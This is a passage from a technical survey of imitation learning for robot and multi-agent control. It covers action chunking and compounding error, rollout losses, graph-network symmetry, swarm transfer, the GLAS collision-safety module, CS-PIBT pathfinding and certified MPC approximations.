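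Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm that assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it. To rule out other explanations, they used a deterministic network as the expert and gave the learner the full state. Executing slightly longer chunks raised success sharply, while predicting further ahead made only a small difference. The arm meets the stability assumption because it tracks commanded positions. The running task does not meet it, and there chunking failed badly but noise injection worked.

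Flocks that command accelerations belong with the running task, while drones that track commanded positions or velocities come closer to the theorem's premises.

### Does chunking work by limiting compounding error?

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, argue instead that chunks help mainly because human demonstrators pause, hesitate and follow plans that the current camera image doesn't show. A learner that sees only the last two images cannot tell how long a pause has lasted, so it may pause for ever or keep switching between plans. Executing a long chunk gets it past the pause and keeps it on one plan.

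They trained diffusion policies on four simulated tasks, mostly with 200 or more demonstrations, and varied how many of 15 predicted actions the robot executed before observing again. With human demonstrations, an intermediate number worked best. With experts that acted only on what the learner could also see, success was highest, or very nearly so, when the robot observed again after every action. On a furniture-assembly task, adding pauses and hidden plans to a scripted expert restored the advantage of executing more actions between observations.

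If compounding error were the main reason for this advantage, reducing it by other means should make short chunks work better. Zeng and colleagues tested this on the same task, but the best chunk length changed little, both when they went from 200 to 1,000 demonstrations and when they ran three rounds of HG-DAgger with 40 corrections each. With 100 demonstrations, however, even the learner trained on the scripted expert without pauses did best with chunks of four. Compounding error therefore seems to matter most when data are scarce. Zeng and colleagues suggest that this could explain the earlier result, since Zhang and colleagues used only 50 or 100 demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues also point out that the expert in that study succeeded only about 70% of the time. Keeping only its successful runs could have made its behaviour appear to depend on the past.

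Giving the learner a longer history removed most of the need for chunks. With 1,000 demonstrations, learners that saw 12 to 20 images and executed fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2% success, compared with 90.6% for the best learner with two images. On two real tasks, dispensing a single pill and sliding paper into a small bag, the best number of actions to execute at a time fell from eight to two when the history grew from two images to eight.

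Lazzati and colleagues reached a related conclusion using delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. They compared success rates on two sets of simulated arm tasks with human demonstrations.

| How the learner acts | 90 household tasks (%) | Hanging a tool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| On the current observation | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| In chunks | 89.2 | 75.2 |
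| With the best fixed delay | 94.0 | 51.6 |
| With a random delay at each step | 93.6 | 71.8 |

Older observations can help because the learner had drifted less when it made them, so they resemble the training data more. For smooth deterministic dynamics, Lazzati and colleagues prove that a delay and a chunk of $k$ steps have the same worst-case bound, proportional to $(k+1)^{T/k}$, provided the learner predicts later actions as accurately as immediate ones. For $T = 100$ and $k = 10$ this is about $2.6 \times 10^{10}$, compared with about $10^{30}$ for a learner that reacts at every step. The bound is still far too large to predict performance, but it shows that the improvement does not require fewer decisions. On the tool task, a fixed delay did not account for all of chunking's advantage. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to an averaging effect, because a learner trained on chunks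 learns to predict the same action from observations of many different ages.

An MPC that starts afresh at each step has no memory, so an agent that sees the whole flock could copy it without chunks. But many solvers start from their previous plan, so an MPC that has begun to swerve left tends to continue left. And a swarm agent with only local observations cannot see everything the expert reacts to, though past observations may contain clues. In both cases a short history may help, as it did for the flocks of Chen and colleagues, without the disadvantages of a chunk.

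### What chunks cost in a group

An agent following a fixed sequence of actions cannot respond to a neighbour's unexpected move. *Action Chunking Proximal Policy Optimization with Feedback Correction* (2026) describes this loss of reactivity for robots in general and restores reactivity with a fast feedback controller that acts within each chunk. For agents that share a space, the effect can be estimated from the distance they cover during a chunk. The 2020 version of *Neural Flocking* updates accelerations every 0.3 time units, so a chunk of eight actions would last 2.4. Two agents approaching each other at a relative speed of 3 would cover 7.2 units in that time, more than three times the minimum separation of 2 in the 2019 version.

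Delayed policies have the same problem, because an agent would react to where its neighbours used to be. Robot arms at a table rarely face other decision-makers, so the experiments above provide little evidence about this problem. In *MIMIC-D*, agents settled on compatible plans by replanning, which longer chunks would have postponed.

A controller trained on sequences of expert steps can still choose each move from a new observation. MAPF-GPT-DDG, which learns from up to 32 consecutive expert steps, does this.

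### Scoring whole rollouts

Behaviour cloning scores each action separately. If the equations of motion are known, training can instead let the learner steer a simulation for several steps and penalize its distance from the recorded run. Balim, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Model-Based Approach to Imitation Learning through Multi-Step Predictions*, write this loss, apart from weights on the two terms, as

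$$\sum_{t}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \Big( \|\hat x_{t+s} - x^*_{t+s}\|^2 + \|\hat a_{t+s-1} - a^*_{t+s-1}\|^2 \Big),$$

where each simulation starts from a recorded state $x^*_t$ and lasts $S$ steps.

In the example where every demonstration stays at zero, let the learner's action be $u = gx + b$, with a small constant error $b$. Behaviour cloning can correct $b$ but provides no information about the gain $g$. In a simulation, the learner's state is $b$ after one step and $(2.05 + g)\,b$ after two, so the loss depends on $g$ and is lower when feedback limits the drift. The expert doesn't have to label the states the learner visits. But if $b$ is exactly zero, the simulation never leaves zero and the loss provides no information about $g$, as with DAgger.

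Long simulations are hard to train on because a change in the learner's parameters affects every later state, and if the learner amplifies deviations, the gradient grows exponentially with $S$. Balim and colleagues avoid backpropagating through the whole simulation by training additional networks to directly predict the state at each of the next $S$ steps. They penalize successive predictions that are inconsistent with the known dynamics and the learner's actions.

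The comparison of methods used a simulated pendulum with 50 demonstrations of 100 steps each and measured the largest distance between the learner's path and the expert's.

| Training loss | Exact measurements | Noisy measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.192 | 0.262 |
| Simulated rollouts | 0.188 | 0.231 |
| Multi-step predictors | 0.167 | 0.213 |

The predictors reduced the error by 13% with exact measurements and by 19% with noisy ones. They also beat both alternatives in almost all tests on four MuJoCo tasks. For linear systems, Balim and colleagues prove a lower error bound than for behaviour cloning, but only for one-step prediction and when the recorded states are accurate compared with the recorded actions. An MPC running in simulation supplies both exactly, so the proven advantage would not apply to it.

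### Longer rollouts for teams of robots

*Curriculum Imitation Learning of Distributed Multi-Robot Policies* (Roche, Sebastián and Montijano, 2025) applies a rollout loss to whole teams of robots. Each robot runs the same policy on its neighbours' relative positions and velocities, and the loss compares the team's simulated states with recorded ones. The method never uses the expert's actions. To keep training stable, the simulations start short and become one step longer every 150 training steps. Roche and colleagues also add random errors to the robots' observations during training to imitate imperfect sensors.

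They trained on 5,000 demonstrations for each of two tasks. In navigation, robots cross a square 5 metres wide to reach their own goals. In passage, they must also get through a gap in a wall. The experts were a centralized policy trained by reinforcement learning and a hand-designed controller. The table compares training on rollouts that grow longer with training on rollouts fixed at five steps, across 200 new runs with the same observation noise as in training.

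| Task | Robots | Observation noise | Goals reached, fixed | Goals reached, growing | Distance from expert, fixed | Distance from expert, growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 6 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Navigation | 6 | 0.25 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Navigation | 12 | 0 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Navigation | 12 | 0.25 | 10.9 | 11.7 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Passage | 6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
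| Passage | 6 | 0.25 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Passage | 12 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Passage | 12 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Growing rollouts did better in every case, including four with intermediate noise that the table omits. But the comparison doesn't show that gradual growth was responsible, because the learner also trained on longer rollouts. With 5,000 training steps, the simulations would have grown to more than 30 steps, over six times the length of the fixed ones. A test with rollouts fixed at 30 steps would separate the effects of growth and length, if training remained stable.

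Observation noise made an even larger difference to the number of goals reached. Roche and colleagues suggest that the noise helps robots get out of blockages. In navigation, the average distance from the expert's path hardly changed, so the noise seems to have mainly affected whether robots ended within 0.25 units of their goals, which counted as reaching them. Even in the best result for passage with twelve robots, almost eight did not reach their goals.

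For a flock, this kind of loss should compare distances between agents instead of absolute positions.

### What each method requires

| Method | From the expert | Model or simulator for training | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | Runs with disturbed actions | None | The expert can recover from the noise |
| Calibrated noise | Recorded runs | Simulator | A way to label the shifted states |
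| Tube augmentation | A robust tube MPC | Model and a limit on disturbances | Deviations stay inside the tube |
| Taylor series imitation | Actions and their derivatives | None | A smooth expert that stabilizes the system |
| Action chunking | Ordinary demonstrations | None | The system is stable without feedback |
| Rollout losses | Recorded states, sometimes actions | Equations of motion | Training stays stable over long rollouts |

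Engineers can meet most of these requirements when they have an MPC expert and a simulated flock, and noise injection is the simplest method to try. It changes one line of the data-collection code, requires no extra MPC solutions and does not let a half-trained learner steer. Engineers can combine it with a rollout loss, which uses the known equations without querying the expert again. On real drones, disturbing the expert risks collisions, so a tube that guarantees a minimum separation may be worth the extra design work. Options are most limited with recordings of birds, because nobody can disturb a bird's decisions in a controlled way or calculate their derivatives. A rollout loss can still use such recordings if there is a good enough model of how birds fly.

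## Built-in structure, run-time safety checks and guarantees

More varied demonstrations and longer rollouts give a learner more cases to learn from. Engineers can also reduce the number of different cases it must learn by building known properties of the problem into the network. For example, exchanging two identical neighbours should not change an agent's action, and a network can be designed to have this property before training begins.

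### Order, rotation and the number of agents

Adding up the neighbours' contributions makes their order irrelevant, without the jumps that sorting by distance causes. Rivière, Hönig and colleagues (2020), in *GLAS*, apply the same small network $\phi$ to the relative position $s_{ij}$ of each neighbour $j$ of agent $i$, add up the outputs and pass the total to a second network $\rho$:

$$\rho\Big(\sum_{j} \phi(s_{ij})\Big).$$

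The total does not depend on the order of the neighbours, and the formula accepts any number of them. But the total tends to grow with the number of neighbours, so a crowd can still produce an unfamiliar input. GLAS uses only the six nearest robots and the six nearest obstacles, which speeds up training and limits evaluation time. This cap also limits how much the total can grow, but it brings back smaller jumps when the sixth and seventh nearest robots or obstacles swap places.

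Engineers can handle rotations by building the symmetry into the network, as in the equivariant networks described earlier, or by adding rotated copies of the training data. *Zero-Shot Scalable Resilience in UAV Swarms* adds copies, using quarter turns and mirror images to make eight versions of every expert run. If a formation appears in training at only one angle, the deployed controller can still meet it up to 45° away from the nearest copy, a gap that a network with built-in symmetry does not have.

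Graph networks make the number of weights independent of the number of agents. The basic operation in the networks of Gama and colleagues is the graph filter

$$Y = \sum_{k=0}^{K} S^k X H_k.$$

Each row of $X$ holds one agent's data. The matrix $S$ has non-zero entries only for pairs of linked agents (and possibly on its diagonal), so each multiplication by $S$ passes information along one link. Training adjusts only the matrices $H_k$, whose size depends on the number of features per agent. One of the flocking networks has 64 features, uses two hops and needs 1,280 weights regardless of flock size.

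### What the transfer theorem covers

Gama and colleagues prove that if renumbering the agents leaves the cost unchanged, the weights that best imitate the expert before renumbering are also the best afterwards. Flocking meets this condition. Pathfinding does not meet it if the input is a shared map on which agent 1 must reach target 1 and agent 2 must reach target 2, because swapping the agents' numbers changes how far they must travel. Gama and colleagues restore the symmetry by centring each agent's map on itself and giving it the direction of its own goal.

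The theorem covers exact renumberings, but a deployed flock will at best resemble a renumbered training flock. For near matches, Gama and colleagues rely on separate stability results. *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks* (2019) shows that a change in the links alters the network's output by at most an amount proportional to the size of the change, provided the filters do not respond too sharply to the eigenvalues of $S$. If the change is measured relative to the existing links, *Stability of Graph Neural Networks to Relative Perturbations* (2019) requires the response to flatten out at large eigenvalues. The filter then cannot separate patterns whose eigenvalues are both large and close together, so it loses some ability to tell situations apart. According to *Stabilizing Filters for Graph Signal Generation* (2026), the limit on the filter's sharpness is the only factor in the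 bound that the designer controls.

These bounds compare two graphs with the same number of agents, so they don't cover a move from 50 agents to 100. Gama and colleagues cite a separate theory of transferability for that case. The bounds also apply only to a single output for a given input, so small differences in output can still build up over a run if the learner's feedback is unstable. The stability guarantees that Gama and colleagues cite for graph-network controllers cover only linear dynamics with quadratic costs. Point-mass agents have linear dynamics, but the collision-avoidance term in flocking is far from quadratic.

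The experimental evidence for transfer is stronger than the theory. After training on 50 agents, a graph network with memory had about 1.5 times the expert's cost, and this ratio hardly changed in flocks of up to 100. Starting speed was a harder shift than flock size in these tests. Both this network and one without memory did worse when the agents started faster, although memory helped.

### From 20 drones to 500

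*Zero-Shot Scalable Resilience in UAV Swarms* reports that a controller trained on swarms of 20 drones transfers to much larger swarms without retraining. When many drones fail at once, the survivors may split into groups that are out of radio contact, and the controller has to bring them back together. The tests used swarms of up to 500, with between 5% and 95% of the drones destroyed.

Each drone observes at most eight active neighbours, three failed ones and a meeting point that was available to all the drones before the damage. The controller assigns each neighbour an attraction and a repulsion, so it can draw groups together while keeping nearby drones apart. It reconnected the swarm in every test. Over the three largest swarm sizes, it took 20.1 seconds on average, compared with 26.6 seconds for the fastest alternative, which requires information about the whole network.

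Two features of the tests made this transfer easier. First, the area grew in proportion to the swarm, from a square 320 metres wide for 20 drones to one 1,600 metres wide for 500. Each drone therefore had 5,120 square metres at both sizes, and before the damage a typical drone had about nine others within its 120-metre radio range. In *Neural Flocking*, larger flocks started in the same square and were more crowded. Second, the shared meeting point removes much of the hidden-information problem, because a group that has lost contact still has a destination. Flying straight to the centre reconnected 99.8% of the large swarms, although it took longer and caused seven times as many collisions.

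The study also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives the resulting changes, averaged over three levels of damage.

| Part removed | Reconnection rate, 100 drones (points) | Reconnection rate, 500 drones (points) | Recovery time, 500 drones (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on neighbours | −0.7 | −11.3 | +27 |
| Positions of failed drones | −4.0 | −43.3 | +51 |
| Shared meeting point | −12.7 | −64.0 | +66 |
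| Reward for resembling the expert | 0.0 | −0.7 | +20 |
| Reward for matching the expert's recovery time | −18.7 | −60.7 | +58 |

The limit on neighbours mattered mainly in the largest swarm, as expected if it protects against unfamiliar crowding. The reward for resembling the expert hardly affected reliability. The expert's main contribution was a time to beat in each scenario, so the result is better evidence about reinforcement learning with a well-designed input than about copying an expert.

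The study proves that the network's internal signals stay bounded however large the swarm is, but states that these results do not guarantee successful transfer. The method does not guarantee safety either. Training penalized close approaches, but drones in the larger swarms still averaged 0.16 collisions each, counting any approach within 10 metres as a collision.

### GLAS and its safety module

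GLAS adds a safety module that can override the learned policy near other robots and obstacles. Each robot must cross a square 8 metres wide to reach its own goal, a task that resembles pathfinding in continuous space. The expert is a centralized planner with access to the whole map. Rivière and colleagues generated about 200,000 demonstrations with 4, 8 or 16 robots and obstacles in 10% or 20% of the grid positions. They then removed everything outside each robot's sensing radius from the data and trained a shared network on 40 million pairs of local observations and actions.

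The executed action $u$ is a weighted average of the learned action $\pi$ and a safety action $b$:

$$u = \alpha\,\pi + (1-\alpha)\,b.$$

For robots that control their velocity directly, the module works as follows:

1. For each object in range, calculate $h = (d - r_{\text{safe}})/(r_{\text{sense}} - r_{\text{safe}})$, where $d$ is the distance to the object's nearest point, $r_{\text{safe}}$ is the robot's radius and $r_{\text{sense}}$ is its sensing radius. This is 0 at contact and 1 at the edge of the sensing range.
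2. Add up $-\log h$ over all these objects. The sum $\psi$ grows without limit as any gap closes.
3. Let $g$ be the gradient of $\psi$ with respect to the robot's position, which points towards danger. Set $b = -k_p\, g$ for a constant $k_p$, so that the safety action pushes the robot away.
4. If every gap exceeds a chosen margin, use $\alpha = 1$ and follow the learned action. (The implementation uses a value slightly below 1.) Otherwise use

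$$\alpha = \frac{k_p\|g\|^2}{k_p\|g\|^2 + |g\cdot\pi|}.$$

The simulations use this version, which sets to zero a constant $k_c$ that would make the robot retreat more firmly. If the learned policy drives a robot straight at a wall at 1 metre per second and the safety action is 3 metres per second in the opposite direction, then $\alpha = 3/(3+1) = 0.75$ and the robot's velocity is $0.75 \times 1 - 0.25 \times 3 = 0$. If the learned action runs parallel to the wall, $g\cdot\pi = 0$ and the robot carries it out in full.

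Rivière and colleagues prove that robots that start far enough apart never collide. The proof makes no assumption about the quality of the learned action, so it holds under policy-induced shift. It also covers any number of robots, because robots outside each other's sensing range cannot be colliding.

The first theorem assumes continuous time, whereas real controllers act in steps. A second theorem covers robots that control their acceleration, but it sets no upper limit on the safety action, so a fast robot near an obstacle may need to brake harder than its motors allow. Rivière and colleagues say that this version withstands disturbances, but they don't state how large the disturbances can be. Their argument relies on a positive $k_c$, but they set $k_c$ to zero in simulation.

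Because every step of the module is differentiable, the network can train on the error in the final action $u$ instead of the error in $\pi$, and so learn to work with the module. For robots that control their acceleration, controllers trained end-to-end in this way used up to 6.25% less control effort on average than those trained on $\pi$ alone.

### Comparison with ORCA

Rivière and colleagues compared GLAS with optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), a standard method in which each robot chooses its own collision-free velocity. Unlike GLAS, ORCA also needs the neighbours' velocities. A robot succeeded if it reached its goal without a collision. With 2 to 16 robots, GLAS had a success rate about 20% higher than ORCA's and solved almost every case.

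None of the tests ran the learned policy without the safety module, so it is unknown how many collisions the module prevented. One variant kept the module but replaced the learned policy with a rule that steers straight for the goal. It performed about as well as ORCA, so the full system's advantage over ORCA came from the learned policy.

With 32 robots, twice the largest number in training, the straight-to-goal rule did better than the learned policy for robots that control their acceleration, although it had done 15–20% worse with 2 to 16 robots. Rivière and colleagues suspect that in a dense crowd, robots using the simple rule push one another out of spots where they would otherwise get stuck. The module could keep robots using the learned policy from colliding at an unfamiliar density, but it could not ensure that the policy made good decisions about where to go.

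The policy also flew up to twelve real quadrotors past obstacles in positions not included in the training grid. It took 5 ms to evaluate with three neighbours on a small onboard processor.

### Why avoiding collisions does not ensure progress

The robot that stopped in front of the wall was safe, but it will stay there if its learned policy keeps steering it toward the wall. ORCA and the straight-to-goal rule also guarantee safety in theory, so most of their failures were probably robots that never reached their goals. In a crowd, the pushes from neighbours on opposite sides can cancel. Then $g$ is close to zero, $\alpha$ can be as well, and the robot hardly moves even though the learned policy might be able to steer it out. The proof for velocity-controlled robots does not cover such deadlocks, and Rivière and colleagues warn that a small disturbance there could make an unprotected controller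 unsafe.

Deadlock is easiest to see in pathfinding. The simplest safety rule cancels any move that would cause a collision and makes the agent wait. If two agents meet in a narrow corridor and the network keeps telling both to go forward, they wait for ever, and so do the agents behind them. *Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search* (2024) points out that this rule uses only one proposed move per agent, although the network assigns a probability to every possible move. The paper's alternative, CS-PIBT, uses them all:

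1. Each agent ranks its five possible moves, either by the network's probabilities or by sampling from them.
2. The agent with the highest priority tries the first move on its list.
3. If an agent that has not yet chosen is in the way, it inherits the priority and has to choose next.
4. If that agent cannot move out of the way, the first one tries the next move on its own list.

In the corridor, the agent with priority can now make the other agent back out if that agent has space behind it. *Work Smarter Not Harder* (2024) found that simple imitation with this rule outperformed large-scale imitation, the approach behind MAPF-GPT. A good collision rule can therefore make up for having much less training data. According to *Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026), several recent methods use the rule.

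CS-PIBT always finds a collision-free set of moves, because all agents can stay where they are. This doesn't guarantee that any agent reaches its goal, since they all wait if the network ranks waiting first for every agent.

A safety rule can cause distribution shift. In *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026), the safety rule CS-PIBT improved most of the results for five learned controllers, but the largest version of MAPF-GPT did worse with it on mazes with few agents. The paper attributes this to unfamiliar inputs at later steps. MAPF-GPT's input includes each agent's last five moves, and the rule may have replaced some of the moves the network chose. The paper also warns that comparisons can mislead if they do not separate the network's contribution from the rule's.

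### An expert designed to tolerate the network's errors

Guarantees for networks that approximate MPC can cover stability as well as safety. Dense training data can bound the network's action error over a whole region, and engineers then design the MPC to tolerate an error of that size.

Alsmeier and colleagues treat an action error of at most $\epsilon$ as a disturbance to the state. Let $L_u$ limit how much the next state changes per unit of action, let $L_x$ limit how much it changes per unit of the current state, and let $\nu$ be the largest outside disturbance per step. After $n$ steps, the real state can differ from the MPC's prediction by at most

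$$r_n = \frac{L_x^n - 1}{L_x - 1}\,(L_u\,\epsilon + \nu).$$

The MPC plans to keep the state at least $r_n$ inside every limit and its own actions $\epsilon$ inside their limits. The real state therefore stays within the original limits even if it strays from the plan by the full $r_n$.

In the reactor study, $L_x = 1.11$, $L_u = 0.05$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\nu = 0.001$. After nine steps, $r_n$ is about 0.05, which narrows the MPC's planning range for each concentration from 0.4 to 0.3. This tightening grows quickly with the prediction horizon. In a second example, with a drone that moves only up and down, a horizon of 30 steps reduces the usable range by 31% for altitude and 37% for speed. A horizon of 60 would make $r_n$ about 51, more than half the width of either range, and leave no admissible states. A feedback law that shrinks deviations could slow this growth.

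If the system starts in the region where the robust MPC has a solution, the network keeps it stable and within its constraints with probability one. This guarantee requires random disturbances with a continuous distribution, so that the state has zero probability of landing exactly on a jump in the control law. The region can be much smaller than the set of states the constraints allow. In the reactor, only 31% of the grid points within the constraints had a usable solution.

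The certificate also depends on an estimated limit on the slope of the MPC's control law. Alsmeier and colleagues measured the slope at 10,000 points and used 3.15 as the limit. If the slope is greater somewhere between those points, the data could be too sparse there for the certificate to hold.

The reactor has four state variables and the drone two, but a fifteen-agent flock has 60, so collecting enough data is infeasible. Local observation is a separate obstacle. If two joint states look the same to an agent but the expert's accelerations in them differ by $D$, the learner must be wrong by at least $D/2$ in one of them. In the earlier example, where unseen agents determined whether the expert swerved 1 unit left or right, $D$ is 2. The MPC would therefore have to tolerate an error of at least 1, which is as large as the swerve.

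### Training on the expert's cost

*Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control* addresses the averaging of different expert solutions. It first trains a network $V$ to predict the MPC's total cost from any state, then trains the controller to minimize

$$\ell(x, u) + V\big(f(x,u)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the immediate cost and $f(x,u)$ is the next state. In the toy problem where the best action is $x$ or $-x$, the next state is $x^2 - u^2$ and both $\ell$ and $V$ are the square of the state. At $x = 1$, either correct action gives a loss of 1, while their average, 0, gives a loss of 2. The controller therefore has a reason to pick one solution.

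With unlimited data, the learned action converges to one of the actions that minimize this loss in every state of the region the data came from. The theorem requires a network that can represent a continuous optimal policy. Such a policy generally doesn't exist when a robot has to choose which side of an obstacle to pass, so the theorem doesn't seem to cover the paper's main experiment.

In that experiment, a robot with a two-dimensional state moved at constant speed past a circular obstacle. Over 500 runs of 100 steps each, the robot was inside the obstacle for 861 steps with behaviour cloning and 108 with the new method. Some of these violations were unavoidable because the robot started too close to the obstacle. The new network took 3.8 microseconds to choose an action, the same as the cloned one.

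A second theorem, for finite data, bounds how far the state can stray in terms of the errors in $V$ and in the controller. It assumes that the system never leaves the region where the MPC has a solution. The largest errors found in the robot's data were 70% of the true value for $V$ and 40% for the controller's loss, so the bound may be too loose to be useful.

The same loss might help a group of agents, although the paper did not test this. It is computed on the joint next state, so it would be high if two agents swerved into each other, even if each had copied a valid expert action.

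### Which shifts the guarantees cover

| Result | What it ensures | Starting states | Outside disturbances | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renumbering theorem | The same weights stay optimal | Only renumbered training cases | None | Same number of agents as in training |
| Graph stability bounds | Similar outputs for similar links | None, since they cover single outputs | None | Same number of agents in both graphs |
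| Bounds for the damaged swarm | Bounded signals inside the network | None | None | Any number of drones |
| GLAS | No collisions | Any with large enough gaps | Some, but without a stated limit | Any number of robots |
| CS-PIBT | No collisions on a grid | Any without a collision | None | Any number of agents |
| Certified approximation | Constraints and stability | Those where the robust MPC has a solution | Up to a stated size | Tested with four state variables |
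| Consistent approximation, unlimited data | Convergence to a best action | The region the data came from | None | Tested with two state variables |
| Consistent approximation, finite data | Stability within a limit set by the errors | Those where the MPC has a solution, if the system stays there | None | Tested with two state variables |

The only guarantees here that cover many interacting agents during a run concern collisions. Collisions are easier to rule out in a large group because engineers can check them pair by pair. Whether a flock forms depends on all the agents together, so guaranteeing that one forms would require analyzing the flock as one large system.

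Engineers can combine a collision rule with statistical model checking, which estimates how often the group succeeds from typical starting states. They need to run those tests with the rule switched on, because the rule changes which states the learner reaches.
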